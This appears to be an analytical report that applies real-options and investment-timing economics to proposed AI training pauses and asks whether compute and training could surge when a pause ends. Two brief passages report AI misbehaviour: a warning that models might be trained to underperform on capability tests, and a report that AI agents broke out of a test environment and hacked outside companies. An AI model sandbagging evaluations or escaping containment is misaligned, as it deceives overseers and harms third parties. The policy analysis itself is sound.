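# AI Pauses with Uncertain End Dates: Investment Timing and the Risk of a Training Surge

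## What an AI pause would stop, and what it would leave running

An AI pause is a temporary halt or cap on training more capable AI models, enforced by one government through law or by several governments on one another. Researchers and campaigners have called for one since at least 2023. No country has yet paused frontier training (the training of the most capable models) and then let it resume. In 2026, more than a thousand employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to prepare for a slowdown, and two members of Congress proposed a law to impose a pause.

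In the simplest version of an AI pause, a government orders every AI company to stop training runs above a certain size and gives no end date. The companies keep their chips, researchers and half-built data centers. When the order ends, whether after six months or three years, companies that kept buying chips and improving their methods could all start the largest training runs in their history within the same few weeks, and AI capability might jump. Companies that cancelled their chip orders and lost their staff might need a year to get back to where they were. Which of these happens depends on how companies invested while they did not know when the pause would end.

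*Compute* means the chips, data centers and electricity used to train and run AI models, and also the amount of calculation they do. A *training run* is the single large computation that produces a new model, and *inference* is running the finished model to serve users. Much of the hardware can do both, so a company barred from training can still earn money by using its chips for inference.

An *irreversible investment* is spending that a company cannot fully recover if the project proves useless. A company cannot recover the electricity and chip time it uses for a training run, even if the government never allows the model's release. Chips keep more of their value because the owner can rent them out or switch them to inference. A half-finished data center hall with power lines for tens of thousands of chips has few other buyers.

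The *hazard rate* of an event is the chance per unit of time that it happens, given that it has not happened yet. A pause with a constant hazard rate of 5% a month has about a 54% chance of surviving its first year (0.95¹²) and lasts 20 months on average. Because the rate is constant, a pause that has run for a year still has 20 months to go on average, so companies learn nothing about the end date by waiting. If the law sets an end date, the hazard rate stays near zero until that day, then jumps to near certainty. If the pause ends when a condition is met, the rate rises as the condition gets closer to being met, and companies can see it rising.

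### Six inputs and four kinds of halt

AI progress depends on chip purchases, data-center construction, algorithm research, data, skilled staff and the training runs themselves. At least four measures are called pauses or discussed alongside them. A training cap forbids runs above some threshold. A full research halt forbids all work on stronger models, including small experiments. A construction moratorium stops new data centers. A release ban lets companies build any model but keeps new ones from the public. The entries below follow from what each rule forbids and assume companies obey.

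| Input | Training cap | Full research halt | Construction moratorium | Release ban |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large training runs | Stop above the cap | Stop | Continue on existing compute | Continue, for internal use |
| Algorithm research | Continues at small scale | Stops | Continues | Continues |
| Data | Continues to accumulate | Only customer logs accumulate | Continues to accumulate | Accumulates, without logs from new models |
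| Chip purchases | Continue | Continue, for inference only | Continue until existing halls fill up | Continue |
| Data-center construction | Continues | Continues, for inference only | Stops | Continues |
| Staff | Stay, on other work | Change jobs or leave | Stay | Stay |

If regulators cap the computation used in training, better algorithms will still let companies train stronger models within the limit. If they cap measured capability instead, they need tests that companies cannot game. In *How to pace the US frontier*, the nonprofit AI Futures Project warns that a company might train its models to underperform on such tests, though it thinks auditors could probably catch this.

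The simplest of the same paper's four options for slowing US development is a strict pause. Companies could use their compute only to run inference for outside customers and would have to leave the rest idle, which would make frontier training impossible. They could still generate training data ahead of time, and human researchers would go on making models cheaper to run. Companies could also get training data through their customers. An outside firm could run a lab's model on many tasks, grade the results and sell them back as training material, or the lab could keep logs of what its customers do. The paper therefore proposes that companies also agree not to buy AI-generated data or train on customer data. Even then, the rule would not limit chip orders or construction, and inference revenue would give companies a reason to continue both.

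A full research halt would close these gaps, but it would have drawbacks. In a comment on the AI Futures Project's announcement of its scenario *AI 2040: Plan A*, one reader argued that restricting giant data centers could fail if nothing else were restricted, because researchers might publish an algorithm efficient enough to run on modest hardware. The commenter wanted legal limits on sharing new results, and ideally the closure of the labs. One of the scenario's authors replied that limits on speech would probably damage the public's ability to judge AI risks. The case for a research halt depends largely on how far algorithm research can get without much compute. Another commenter estimated that about 90% of algorithmic progress depends on scale, in which case rules on compute would slow most research too, but that figure is a guess from a forum thread.

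A construction moratorium has nearly the opposite effect of a training cap. Training continues in existing data centers, but the stock of compute eventually stops growing. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, objects that a ban on data centers would also block the use of new AI resources on other problems. A release ban limits companies' capabilities the least. When it ends, the models available to the public suddenly improve, though those models may have existed for months.

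A hastily arranged international pause could be blunter than any of these. Without inspection technology ready in advance, the AI Futures Project expects that each country might have to switch off the large majority of its AI chips for a time, which would stop inference as well as training on those chips. Companies would have little reason to buy more chips while the ones they had sat idle, so this crude pause might well end with a smaller stock of chips than a careful one.

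### Before, during and after

*Bunching* is economists' term for an unusual concentration of investments just before or just after a policy date. A pause of unknown length has two such dates, its start and its end, and companies can also build up stocks between them.

Companies that see a pause coming have reason to do more work before it starts. They can begin a large training run early, so that a stronger model is ready to serve customers when the rule takes effect, and they can generate data while it is still allowed. How much of this they do depends on how much notice they get. Legislation gives them plenty of notice. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, announced the senator's pause bill on 3 September 2026, and no vote can come before 2027. Companies get no notice when an emergency causes the pause. After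 OpenAI's own AI agents broke out of a test environment and hacked outside companies in July 2026, its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the incident had forced the company to pause its model training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

During the pause, companies can stockpile only what the rule still allows. Under a training cap, that means chips, buildings, data, algorithms tested at small scale, and detailed plans for the next run. Staff are harder to keep, since people without interesting work find other jobs. The result is an *overhang*, an unused ability to train stronger models. The AI Futures Project calls the hardware part "dry tinder" and expects more of it from an international agreement than from a domestic one, because the international pause could last longer. It estimates that China would need about a year to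 catch up if the United States halted alone, so a purely American pause could gain about that much time. An agreement between the two countries could hold for years or even decades while compute accumulates.

When a pause ends, companies can act on both a backlog and an overhang. The *backlog* consists of projects that were ready to start during the pause, such as a training run that a company had fully designed on the day the rule arrived. The overhang is the stock of chips and better algorithms that built up in the meantime. Backlog affects how many runs start at once, and overhang affects how large each of them can be, so spending can surge without a surge in capability, and the reverse. If fifty companies order chips in the same week, they may only push up prices and lengthen the wait for delivery. A single company with a full data center and three years of better algorithms could produce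 a surprisingly capable model with hardly any new spending. Companies also shrink the backlog when they rush runs through before the pause begins.

### What would end each proposal

None of the proposals current in December 2026 ends on a fixed date. Even the best-known early call, a 2023 open letter, set only a minimum. It urged labs to stop training systems stronger than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for "at least 6 months". *AI Data Center Moratorium*, a March 2026 bill from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, quotes that letter and cites a later call to prohibit superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that developers can build it safely. The bill itself would halt data-center construction until a later law expressly ends the moratorium.

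The letter "Pacing the Frontier", which appeared on 28 July 2026, asks the US government to support international work on the tools needed "to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", meaning AI research that AI systems themselves carry out. The tools are for use if a slowdown ever becomes necessary, Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. The letter does not call for a pause, and it leaves open what would make a slowdown necessary, how long it would last and what would end it. A day after the letter appeared, thezvi counted 1,224 signers from frontier labs in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* and noted that OpenAI and Anthropic had both endorsed it. IFP later put the number above 1,300.

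IFP calls the term "pacing" vague and proposes a version triggered by thresholds, which experts would set for the kinds of automated research that carry severe risks. Once a company crossed a threshold, the government would give it incentives to move compute and staff from that research to inference, new applications or safety work. The proposal implies that this shift would be temporary, since the safety work is supposed to make the automated research acceptable again. IFP adds that AI capabilities might still improve much faster under this policy than they do today, so it is very different from a pause that caps training.

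*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's summary of the bill, describes a pause on advanced AI development that would last until a new federal regulator is running and has set clear rules and procedures for reviewing models. The summary gives no deadline for either step and does not define "advanced", although Representative Greg Casar has said that the bill would not pause all AI systems. Violators would face up to 20 years in prison, and companies would face a "corporate death penalty".

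The rules that follow the pause matter just as much for investment. According to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), companies would then have to submit plans to the new department before development and win its approval before releasing a model to the public. A company with its plans ready on the first day would presumably be among the first reviewed, which is a reason to keep preparing throughout the pause. The bill's separate ban on superintelligence has no end date. It also covers "precursor" traits, including the ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, or to modify the system's own functions. The libertarian magazine Reason objects, in *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), that by the sponsors' own account AI already in use has such traits. If that is correct, many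 of the systems that companies would want to train next would still be illegal after the pause ended.

The bill has not moved since the Senate sent it to its Commerce Committee in September, as Gioino (2026) reported in *Bernie Sanders declared AI a national emergency* on 2 December. Sanders plans to bring it back in January, when Democrats take control of both chambers. For now, the hazard rate of the pause starting matters more to companies than the hazard rate of it ending.

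The most detailed timetable is Plan A, which the AI Futures Project offers as a recommendation, not a forecast. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, the United States and China would first track down nearly all AI chips and move them into data centers that each side can inspect. From the early 2030s, the two countries would raise a shared ceiling on AI capability. In the mid-2030s they would stop at systems about as able as the best human experts and use them to work on alignment, the problem of making AI reliably pursue the goals people intend. Around 2040, if they judged the problem solved, they would hand some government functions to AI, and the move to superintelligence would follow.

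The year 2040 is therefore a guess about when a condition will hold. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog and wrote some of the scenario's text, says that the scenario moves quickly to superintelligence after 2040 for the sake of the story and that waiting until 2100 would be fine. Rodriguez and Cox, in their summary of an interview about the plan, likewise note that the pause can continue indefinitely if alignment stays unsolved.

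The world would enter this pause with far more compute than it has now and would use it to run AI systems. In the scenario, governments pay citizens a dividend pegged to compute, and the dividend rises from $25,000 a person in 2033 to $1.6 million in 2035. Little except the agreement would stop anyone from using the compute for training again, and Alexander expects the agreement to end eventually. He points out that the nuclear deal with Iran barely lasted two years, and that the New START arms treaty between the United States and Russia was suspended in 2023 and expired in 2026. He also allows for the possibility that China hides about 1.5% of its chips, which the project calculates would take more than a decade to yield a decisive advantage.

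Plan A is meant to end when a condition that everyone can monitor is met, but it could also end unintentionally in any year. A pause by the United States alone could end unintentionally too. The AI Futures Project puts the US lead over China at about four to eight months and says that Washington could speed up again if Chinese dominance became imminent.

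## Theory: when one firm waits and when it builds

A company that prepares for the end of a pause spends money before it knows when it can train again. Economists have studied such decisions as *real options* since the early 1980s. A real option is the right, but not the obligation, to make an investment later. A company that owns an empty plot beside a power line has one, and so does a company with a finished design for a training run. The option is valuable because the company can watch events and drop the project if they go badly, and the company gives up that value when it invests.

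### What a firm gains by waiting

Business schools teach firms to invest whenever a project's future income, discounted to today, exceeds its cost. Pindyck (1990), in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment*, uses a widget factory to show where this rule fails. The factory costs $800 and makes one widget a year forever. A widget sells for $100 today. Next year the price will move to $150 or $50, with equal odds, and stay there. At an interest rate of 10%, the factory is worth $1,100 today, so a firm that builds at once gains $300.

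A firm that waits a year can choose to build only if the price has risen. Half the time it pays $800 for a factory worth $1,650, and half the time it pays nothing, so waiting is worth $386 in today's money. That is $86 more than building now, even though the firm loses a year of sales, because it avoids paying $800 for a factory worth $550.

The firm waits only if it can't get its money back after building and can still build later. If it had to choose between building today and never building, it would build today. It would also build today if the factory cost less than $642, or if the price had more than an 88% chance of rising, because a year of lost sales would then outweigh the benefit of avoiding a factory that loses money.

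### The investment threshold

News about most projects arrives all the time and not just once. Robert McDonald and Daniel Siegel solved the general problem in *The Value of Waiting to Invest* (1982), where both the benefits and the cost of a project move at random. Pindyck works through a version with a fixed cost. A firm can pay I at any time and receive a project worth V. The value V follows a geometric Brownian motion, which means that it has a steady average growth rate and that random shocks push it up or down by some percentage at every instant:

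dV = αV dt + σV dz

Here α is the average growth rate, dz is a random shock that averages zero, and σ is the volatility, roughly the standard deviation of the yearly percentage change. The firm knows V today but can only guess at V in three years, and the range of likely values widens the further ahead it looks.

Let F(V) be the value of the option to invest. An option pays no income while the firm holds it, so its owner's whole return comes from changes in F. Investors will hold it only if that return matches what they could earn elsewhere, and this requirement leads to the equation

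½σ²V²F″ + (r − δ)VF′ − rF = 0

where r is the interest rate and δ is the cost of delay. To be exact, δ is the gap between the return that investors demand from such a project and its growth rate α. If the finished project would pay out income every year, δ is that income as a share of V, and the firm forgoes it by waiting.

Three conditions determine the solution. The option is worth nothing if V is zero. At the threshold V\*, where the firm invests, the option is worth the payoff from investing, V\* − I. The option's value and the payoff must also have the same slope there, so F′(V\*) = 1, because otherwise the firm could do better by investing slightly earlier or later.

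A function of the form F = aV^β satisfies the equation when

β = ½ − (r − δ)/σ² + √( [(r − δ)/σ² − ½]² + 2r/σ² )

At the threshold the conditions become aV\*^β = V\* − I and βaV\*^(β−1) = 1. Dividing one by the other gives V\*/β = V\* − I, and therefore

V\* = [β/(β − 1)] × I

β is always greater than 1, so the fraction is too, and the firm should wait until the project is worth more than it costs. Higher volatility lowers β towards 1, which increases the required markup over cost.

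With Pindyck's numbers, r and δ are both 4% and volatility is 20% a year. The terms in (r − δ) vanish and β = ½ + √(¼ + 2) = 2, so the markup is 2/(2 − 1) = 2. A company should therefore build a computing cluster that costs $100 million only once it is worth at least $200 million. If the cluster is worth $150 million today, building gains $50 million, but keeping the option to build is worth $56.25 million (V²/4I), so the company waits. The threshold would be about $142 million at a volatility of 10% and about $276 million at 30%.

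The threshold rises because a firm that waits collects the whole gain if V rises, but keeps its money and loses at most the value of the option if V falls. A wider spread of outcomes improves the good cases and leaves the bad ones almost unchanged, so waiting becomes more attractive. This holds even for a risk-neutral firm. Pindyck thinks it helps explain why oil companies in the mid-1980s, when oil prices had fallen and become harder to predict, paid more than ever for offshore leases but spent less on developing them.

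### When delay is expensive

A higher cost of delay, δ, weakens the case for waiting. If δ is 8% instead of 4%, with everything else unchanged, the threshold for the $100 million cluster drops from $200 million to about $139 million. As δ grows without limit, the threshold approaches the cluster's cost, which is the threshold under the business-school rule.

Delay is very expensive in the AI industry. Newkirk, Gerber and colleagues (2026), in *Speed-to-Power Dominates Energy Costs for AI Data Centers*, compared ways of powering an AI data center across the continental United States. In some regions a new site can take more than five years to get a grid connection, and buyers of new gas turbines wait four to seven years. The researchers valued a chip's idle time at what its owner could have earned by renting it out, which is $2.40 an hour for Nvidia's H100. At that rate, a site with 100,000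 chips forgoes about $2.1 billion for each year its opening is delayed. With this loss included, an off-grid, direct-current system of solar panels and batteries was the cheapest choice in 85% of locations, although it was rarely the cheapest on energy cost alone. With faster delivery of gas turbines, the share fell to 55%.

Long construction can reverse the effect of uncertainty. *Time-to-Build and the Inverse U-Shape Investment-Uncertainty Relationship* (Maoz, 2008) reworks a 1996 model by Avner Bar-Ilan and William Strange in which a firm must start building well before it earns anything. When construction is quick, more uncertainty reduces investment, as in Pindyck's case. When construction is slow enough, adding some uncertainty increases investment, and only adding a lot reduces it. The longer construction takes, the wider the range in which uncertainty increases investment. This happens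 because a firm that waits for good news before building misses the good years, while the option to abandon the site limits the loss from starting early. A data center that needs five years to get power fits this description much better than a training run of a few months.

### Stokey's wait and boom

In Pindyck's model, a firm has a single project and keeps receiving news indefinitely. The end of a pause is closer to a one-time event, after which companies know the rules again. *Wait-and-see* (Stokey, 2016) models such an event, a tax reform that everyone expects but whose new rate nobody knows yet. In the model, firms stop investing before the reform and carry out the postponed projects afterwards in a temporary boom.

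The firm in her model receives a steady flow of new projects, such as sites for shops or plots for factories. It decides how much to invest in each one and can never change that amount. Doubling the investment in a project more than doubles its cost. In her numerical example, putting one unit of capital into one project costs 6.75, while splitting it between two projects costs 4.25. A firm that has saved up projects can therefore invest the same total more cheaply.

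Stokey proves that the firm always stops investing for some period before a reform on a known date, unless it already knows the new rate. In the proof, a firm that holds back some projects for a short time just before the reform can choose the right size for them once it knows the rate, and it saves on costs by spreading investment more evenly. That saving shrinks in proportion to the length of the wait, while the lost profit shrinks with the square of the length, so the saving always exceeds the lost profit if the wait is short enough. The stop is brief if the firm is almost sure of the new rate.

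In Stokey's example the tax rate is 25%, and in six months it will become 15% or 35%, with slightly better odds for the cut. The firm immediately stops investing for the whole six months. Its factories wear out, its stock of unused projects grows, and after about six weeks it begins saving cash. When the new rate arrives, its capital jumps. If taxes fall, the firm wants to invest so much in each project that its cash runs out, and it works through the remaining projects over the following weeks. If taxes rise, it invests less in each, funds all of them at once and pays the leftover cash to its shareholders. Investment booms in both cases, but the boom is larger after a tax cut. An earlier version of the paper, *Wait-and-See* (2013), has an example in which taxes can only rise, by either 2 or 22 percentage points, and the firm still stops for six months and then invests in a burst.

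Stokey also considers a random reform date with a constant hazard rate. If the hazard rate is high, the firm builds up projects and cash and holds them until the reform comes. If it is low enough, the firm invests as usual, because it would lose too much profit by waiting for news that may be years away. An imminent decision with unknown terms should therefore stop much investment, while a vague threat of future regulation should stop little.

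The boom depends on assumptions that only partly fit AI companies. The projects have to be exclusive, because no firm would postpone a project that a rival could take over. AI projects usually are not exclusive, since several labs are trying to train similar models. But a pause holds back rivals too, so a postponed training run is still available when the pause ends. Projects also have to stay useful while the firm stores them. A site with a power connection does, but the design of a training run goes out of date as research continues. Stokey expects firms to carry out projects that age quickly right away and store the durable ones. During a pause, AI companies could not carry out the projects that age quickly, so they would have to update or abandon them.

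Stokey also assumes that the firm cannot adjust an investment after making it. This is nearly true of a training run but less true of a data center, which a company can expand one hall at a time. Finally, costs have to rise steeply with the size of each project, which seems plausible where the local grid limits each site. Stokey assumes that the firm cannot borrow, but she says this is mostly for convenience.

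A pause differs greatly from Stokey's model, in which the firm could legally invest the whole time and chooses not to. A training cap leaves companies that choice only for their data centers, so her result applies mainly to those. If companies expect the pause to end soon but do not know what the new rules will allow, they have a reason to delay building data centers. Generous rules would then produce a larger boom than strict ones, as a low tax rate does in her model.

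### A policy that can switch on or off

In Pindyck's and Stokey's models, more uncertainty means less investment today. Kevin Hassett and Gilbert Metcalf (1999), in *Investment with Uncertain Tax Policy*, showed that the result depends on how the policy changes. When they let the tax burden drift up and down continuously, like Pindyck's V, more uncertainty raised the threshold and delayed investment. They then modelled an investment tax credit that stays at one level for a while and then jumps to another. In that case more uncertainty sped up investment, because firms that had the credit wanted to build before they could lose it.

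Suppose a government credit covers $100 of the $800 cost of Pindyck's factory. Building now is then worth $400. Waiting is worth $432 if the credit is certain to last, so the firm waits, but only $386 if the credit is certain to disappear next year, so the firm builds. The firm builds once the chance of losing the credit passes 70%. The possibility of a future credit has the opposite effect. A firm that can build a $600 factory without help gains $500 by building now and $477 by waiting, so it builds. If it sees more than a one-in-three chance that the government will introduce a $100 credit next year, it waits.

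The right to train works like the credit, so a company that expects a pause gains from an early start only if it can keep what it started. Governments have sometimes cut payments to wind and solar plants that were already running, and by one estimate Spain's changes reduced the expected income of many projects by 40%. *Green Investment under Policy Uncertainty and Bayesian Learning* (Hagspiel, Dalby and colleagues, 2018) cites a finding by Trine Boomsma and Kristin Linnerud that the risk of losing a subsidy slows investment if the cut also hits existing plants and speeds it up otherwise. In the paper's own model, where cuts do hit existing plants, investors are less likely to build when a cut seems more imminent, and they prefer a lower subsidy that they expect to last.

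For AI, much would depend on whether companies can finish training runs that are already under way when a pause begins. If they can, they have a strong reason to start early. If regulators would stop those runs partway, a company that rushed would have spent money on an unfinished model.

### Adapting the theory to a pause

None of these economists modelled an AI pause, and the adaptation below is original to this report. The nearest formal match is Arai and Takenaka's *Constrained optimal stopping under a regime-switching model* (2022). In their model, the economy switches at random between two states, each ending at a constant hazard rate, and an investor may act in only one of them. While investment is barred, the option to invest is worth its expected value when investment is next allowed, discounted to today.

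The discount can be small, so a ban on training now can leave most of the value of training later. Suppose the project will be worth the same whenever the window opens. If the window opens at a hazard rate of λ a year and the interest rate is r, the closed option keeps a share λ/(λ + r) of its value. A pause that lasts 20 months on average has a λ of 0.6, so at 4% interest the option keeps about 94%. If the average were ten years, it would keep about 71%.

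A postponed run does not necessarily start on the day the ban ends. Suppose the earlier project, which costs 100 and has a threshold of 200, a volatility of 20% and no upward trend, is worth 160 when a three-year pause begins. Without the pause, it would have about a 46% chance of reaching 200 and starting during those three years. With the pause, there is about a 21% chance that it is worth more than 200 on the last day. The difference is the chance that its value passes 200 during the pause but falls back below it by the end. Both figures are higher if AI projects tend to rise in value over time. The values of different projects also move together, since they all depend on demand for AI, so a pause might end with most of the postponed runs worth starting or with hardly any.

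While the pause lasts, the company must decide whether to prepare. Suppose a cluster costs 100 and the interest rate is zero. The cluster is worth 150 if the pause ends within a year, which has probability p, and 40 in other uses if it does not. A company that waits can still buy the cluster after the pause ends, but it may be late and incur a penalty.

If p = 0.5 and there is no penalty for being late, building now has an expected value of 0.5 × 150 + 0.5 × 40 − 100 = −5. If the company waits, it builds only if the pause ends and expects 0.5 × 50 = 25, so it waits. If p = 0.8 and the penalty is 40, building yields 0.8 × 150 + 0.2 × 40 − 100 = 28 and waiting yields 0.8 × (50 − 40) = 8, so the company builds. The company may also build when the pause is as likely to continue as to end. If p = 0.5, the penalty is 40, and the cluster is worth 90 in a continued pause because its chips can serve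 inference customers, building yields 20 and waiting yields 5.

In all of these cases, the company should build if p times the lateness penalty is larger than (1 − p) times the loss on the cluster if the pause continues. That loss is 60 when the cluster is worth 40 in other uses, and 10 when it is worth 90. For each case, the rule gives a break-even chance above which the company builds. The last row of the table applies the rule to preparation that costs 100 and is worth nothing unless training resumes.

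| Investment | Chance that the pause ends within a year | Penalty for being late | Value in other uses | Build now | Wait | Break-even chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specialized cluster, no hurry | 50% | 0 | 40 | −5 | 25 | 100% |
| Specialized cluster, in a hurry | 80% | 40 | 40 | 28 | 8 | 60% |
| Chips that can serve inference | 50% | 40 | 90 | 20 | 5 | 20% |
| Training-only preparation | 50% | 40 | 0 | −25 | 5 | 71% |

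With a constant hazard rate, p stays the same throughout the pause. A break-even chance of 20% a year corresponds to a hazard rate of about 1.8% a month, 60% to about 7.4%, and 71% to about 9.9%. A company that estimates the hazard rate at 5% a month would buy chips from the first day and keep putting off the specialized cluster and the training-only preparation until the pause ended.

Companies would not know the hazard rate, though, and would learn about it during the pause. In the model of Hagspiel and colleagues, investors receive a stream of signals about how soon a subsidy cut will come, and the chance to learn more gives them a reason to postpone investing. In a pause, each month without an end is evidence that the hazard rate is low. Suppose a company thinks the rate is equally likely to be 5% or 20% a month. At the start, it puts the chance of an end within a year at about 70%. After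 six months without an end, it should put the chance of the lower rate at 74%, and the chance of an end in the coming year falls to about 58%. A company with a break-even of 60% would order the specialized cluster at the start but not after six months, though it would keep buying chips.

The chance p also has to account for the rules that follow the pause. Suppose the pause has an 80% chance of ending within a year, and if it ends, the new rules have a 70% chance of allowing runs large enough to need the cluster. Then p is 56%, and the company that built in the table's second row would wait. The approval rules in the Sanders and Casar bill would force companies to estimate this second probability too.

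The one-year example ignores that chips built early would still have some value for training if the pause ended in its second or third year. Counting that value favours building early, but newer chips will be better by then, which favours waiting. The figure of 90 for inference depends on customers. It could fall if many companies switched their chips to inference at once, and it would fall close to zero in an international pause that idled most chips. The penalty of 40 is a guess, and it depends largely on what rivals do.

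With those cautions, the model predicts that companies would keep buying chips during a training cap even if they thought an early end unlikely, because they would lose little by being wrong. They would spend on plans useful only for training only if the plans were cheap or an early end looked likely. A plan that costs 10 breaks even at the same 20% chance of an early end as the chips, since the company can lose only 10 on either. Companies would therefore complete designs on paper but delay large data-preparation projects and spending on teams kept only for the next big run.

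Companies' readiness would then depend on how the pause ends. If it ended without warning, many would have full data centers but unfinished training plans, and would need time before starting their largest runs. If everyone could see the end approaching, p would rise past 71% before the last day, and companies would have both the chips and the plans when the ban lifted.

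## Theory: why many firms may move at once

Several companies can be ready on the day a pause ends and still start their training runs months apart, so a surge needs something that lines up their decisions. A common release date does this even if the companies ignore one another, because projects pile up while the law forbids them and all become legal on the same day. A foreseeable policy change can set off a *run*, a sudden mass of investment by many competing firms. Companies may also race, each investing early because it fears coming second. A release date produces a surge after a pause, a run usually comes before a pause, and a race can happen before or after.

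### A backlog released on one day

The earlier example project had about a 46% chance of starting within three years if there was no pause. If there was a three-year pause, the project had about a 21% chance of being worth starting on the day it ended. If 100 such projects rose and fell in value independently, about 21 would start together that day, as many as would normally start in 16 months.

The companies can all start projects at the same time without forecasting the end date or knowing anything about their rivals. A surprise end would release the same 21 projects as an announced one, provided the companies had kept them ready. Total investment is still lower than it would have been, because 21 projects have begun by that day instead of 46.

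### Bartolini's run on a cap

Runs involve more calculation. Bartolini's *Competitive runs* (1993) studies a market that anyone can enter until it reaches a size set by the government. Di Corato and Maoz's *Market Imperfections and Competitive Runs under Uncertainty* (2018) rebuilds his argument step by step.

Each factory in this market makes one unit, and the price is B/Q, where B is the randomly moving strength of demand and Q is the number of factories. When the price gets high, new firms enter and push it down. Owners therefore bear the full loss when demand falls but get only part of the gain when it rises, so firms enter only when the price is well above the level that covers their costs. The price must be β/(β − 1) times that level. This multiple is the same as for a single firm, and it equals 2 at an interest rate of 4% and a volatility of 20%. As demand grows, firms build factories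 one at a time.

Now suppose the government allows only 100 factories. Once the hundredth opens, nobody else can enter, and the price can rise without limit. Firms competing for the last permit will therefore accept a price that just covers costs, p. They take it when B = p × 100. Without the cap, firms would have entered when B = [β/(β − 1)] × p × Q. The two conditions hold at the same level of demand when

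Q̃ = [(β − 1)/β] × 100

Firms enter gradually until the number of factories reaches Q̃. They then take all the remaining permits at once, because one firm's entry no longer raises the level of demand that the next firm needs. If β is 2, 50 factories open gradually and the other 50 open at the same moment, which halves the price. This run starts at 70 factories if volatility is 10%, and at 36 if it is 30%.

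Di Corato and Maoz assume that the factories harm outsiders, which is why the government wants a cap. The cap reduces the final number of factories but leads firms to build many of them earlier. In their model, the extra harm from earlier building exceeds the harm the cap prevents, so a cap is worse than no cap.

### Maoz and Ruble's run before a cost increase

Few policies close an industry permanently. In *Competitive equilibrium, investment runs, and renewable energy subsidies* (Maoz and Ruble, 2025), firms can keep entering after the policy changes, but at a higher cost. A unit of capacity costs k until the industry reaches a trigger size and k′ afterward, because a subsidy ends or a tax begins. Everyone knows the trigger size and the new cost.

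When the industry is far below the trigger, firms enter gradually, as they would without the policy. At a certain size, still well short of the trigger, a mass of firms enters at once and brings the industry up to the trigger. Nobody else enters until demand has grown enough to justify the higher cost, and then gradual entry resumes.

Maoz and Ruble argue that firms rush in because the higher cost will keep future competitors out for longer, so the price can climb further before new entry pushes it down. They reject the more obvious explanation, that firms are hurrying to collect the subsidy. Firms already in the market would earn excess profits from the higher price, but outsiders anticipate those profits and enter until the price has dropped far enough to cancel them. A firm that joins the run therefore gains nothing over a firm that stays out.

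They support this by changing the policy so that operating costs rise for every firm, including early entrants. Early entrants then have no special terms to keep, but a run still occurs. It comes later and is smaller than when costs rise only for newcomers.

The table uses their examples, in which capacity costs 1,000 before any subsidy, the interest rate is 4%, demand has no trend, and the subsidy ends when capacity reaches 100. The last three columns come from dividing their figures.

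| Subsidy that ends | Volatility | Capacity added in the run | Immediate fall in price | Demand growth needed before anyone else enters | Welfare loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 8% | 44 | 21% | 68% | 5% |
| 500 | 8% | 49 | 24% | 162% | 29% |
| 250 | 12% | 53 | 26% | 81% | 4% |
| 500 | 12% | 61 | 31% | 191% | 27% |

The run is larger when the cost rises by more and when demand is more volatile. It is smaller and later when firms are unsure how much the cost will rise, even if the expected rise is the same. Each extra increase in cost protects existing firms less than the one before, so an uncertain increase protects them less on average than a certain one. The welfare loss is relative to a surprise withdrawal of the subsidy and excludes any harm or benefit to outsiders.

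Firms may also doubt that the policy will change at all. In work on immigration quotas, Michele Moretto and Sergio Vergalli found that this kind of doubt could prevent a run. Maoz and Ruble cite this finding but leave open whether it holds for a subsidy. They also expect a subsidy that ends in stages to produce either two runs or a single larger one, so a few steps may not smooth the response.

The trigger in their model is a size rather than a date. They expect a known date to have much the same effect, although they could solve that version only numerically. Solar and wind installations have jumped before announced subsidy cuts.

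### Why these runs come before a pause

A pause that companies can see coming resembles an extreme version of Maoz and Ruble's cost increase, in which no new frontier model can enter at any price. A model finished just before the pause will earn more for longer, because no stronger rival will appear until the pause ends. Since companies know this, they would start training runs until competition among the last models to enter had used up the extra profit.

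An unknown end date barely weakens this motive. If a model earns a steady extra profit for as long as the pause lasts, then at 4% interest, a pause certain to last 20 months is worth 1.61 years of that profit in today's money. A pause with a constant hazard rate of ending and an average length of 20 months is worth 1.56 years, only 3% less. Doubt about whether the pause will begin matters much more, because a company that trains early for a pause that never comes gets no protection.

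AI models trained in a rush might be smaller than the ones companies would otherwise have trained. *The effects of possible policy withdrawal on investment timing and investment size* (Nagy and Kort, 2018) models a single investor who chooses when to build and how much. As the loss of a tax credit becomes more likely, the investor builds earlier, as in Hassett and Metcalf's model, but also builds less.

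At the end of a pause, by contrast, entry is about to become cheaper, so no firm would pay the high cost the day before. When the cost drops, the industry immediately expands to the size demand supports. If the industry was just at its entry threshold when the pause began, the price is B/Q, and demand grew by 60% during the pause, capacity would jump by 60%. This jump is a backlog rather than a run, because its size depends on how much demand built up and it would happen even if nobody had foreseen the end date.

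A run could follow a pause only if companies expected training to be restricted again. For example, a government might end the pause but cap the industry's total training compute and allocate it first come, first served. That would recreate Bartolini's cap, and companies would claim the whole allowance early. A trial period that ended with a vote on restoring the pause would have a similar effect. If companies expected the rules to keep loosening, they would have a reason to delay some of their training.

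### Races, and races that nobody starts

In the models of runs, thousands of small firms respond to a price that none of them controls. When only two or three firms compete, each must also predict how the others will react to it. Weeds (2000), in *Strategic Delay in a Real Options Model of R&D Competition*, analysed two firms that could each pay for a research project aimed at the same patent. A project succeeds at a constant hazard rate, only the first firm to succeed gets the patent, and the patent's value changes randomly.

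A firm that starts first may win the patent before its rival has begun. But its start also makes waiting riskier for the rival, which may lose the patent altogether, so the rival soon follows. If the advantage of going first is strong, one firm starts early and the other joins later, and fear of the rival destroys most of the value of waiting. Otherwise, both firms may hold back because each knows that starting would set off a race, and then start together later than a firm with no rival would.

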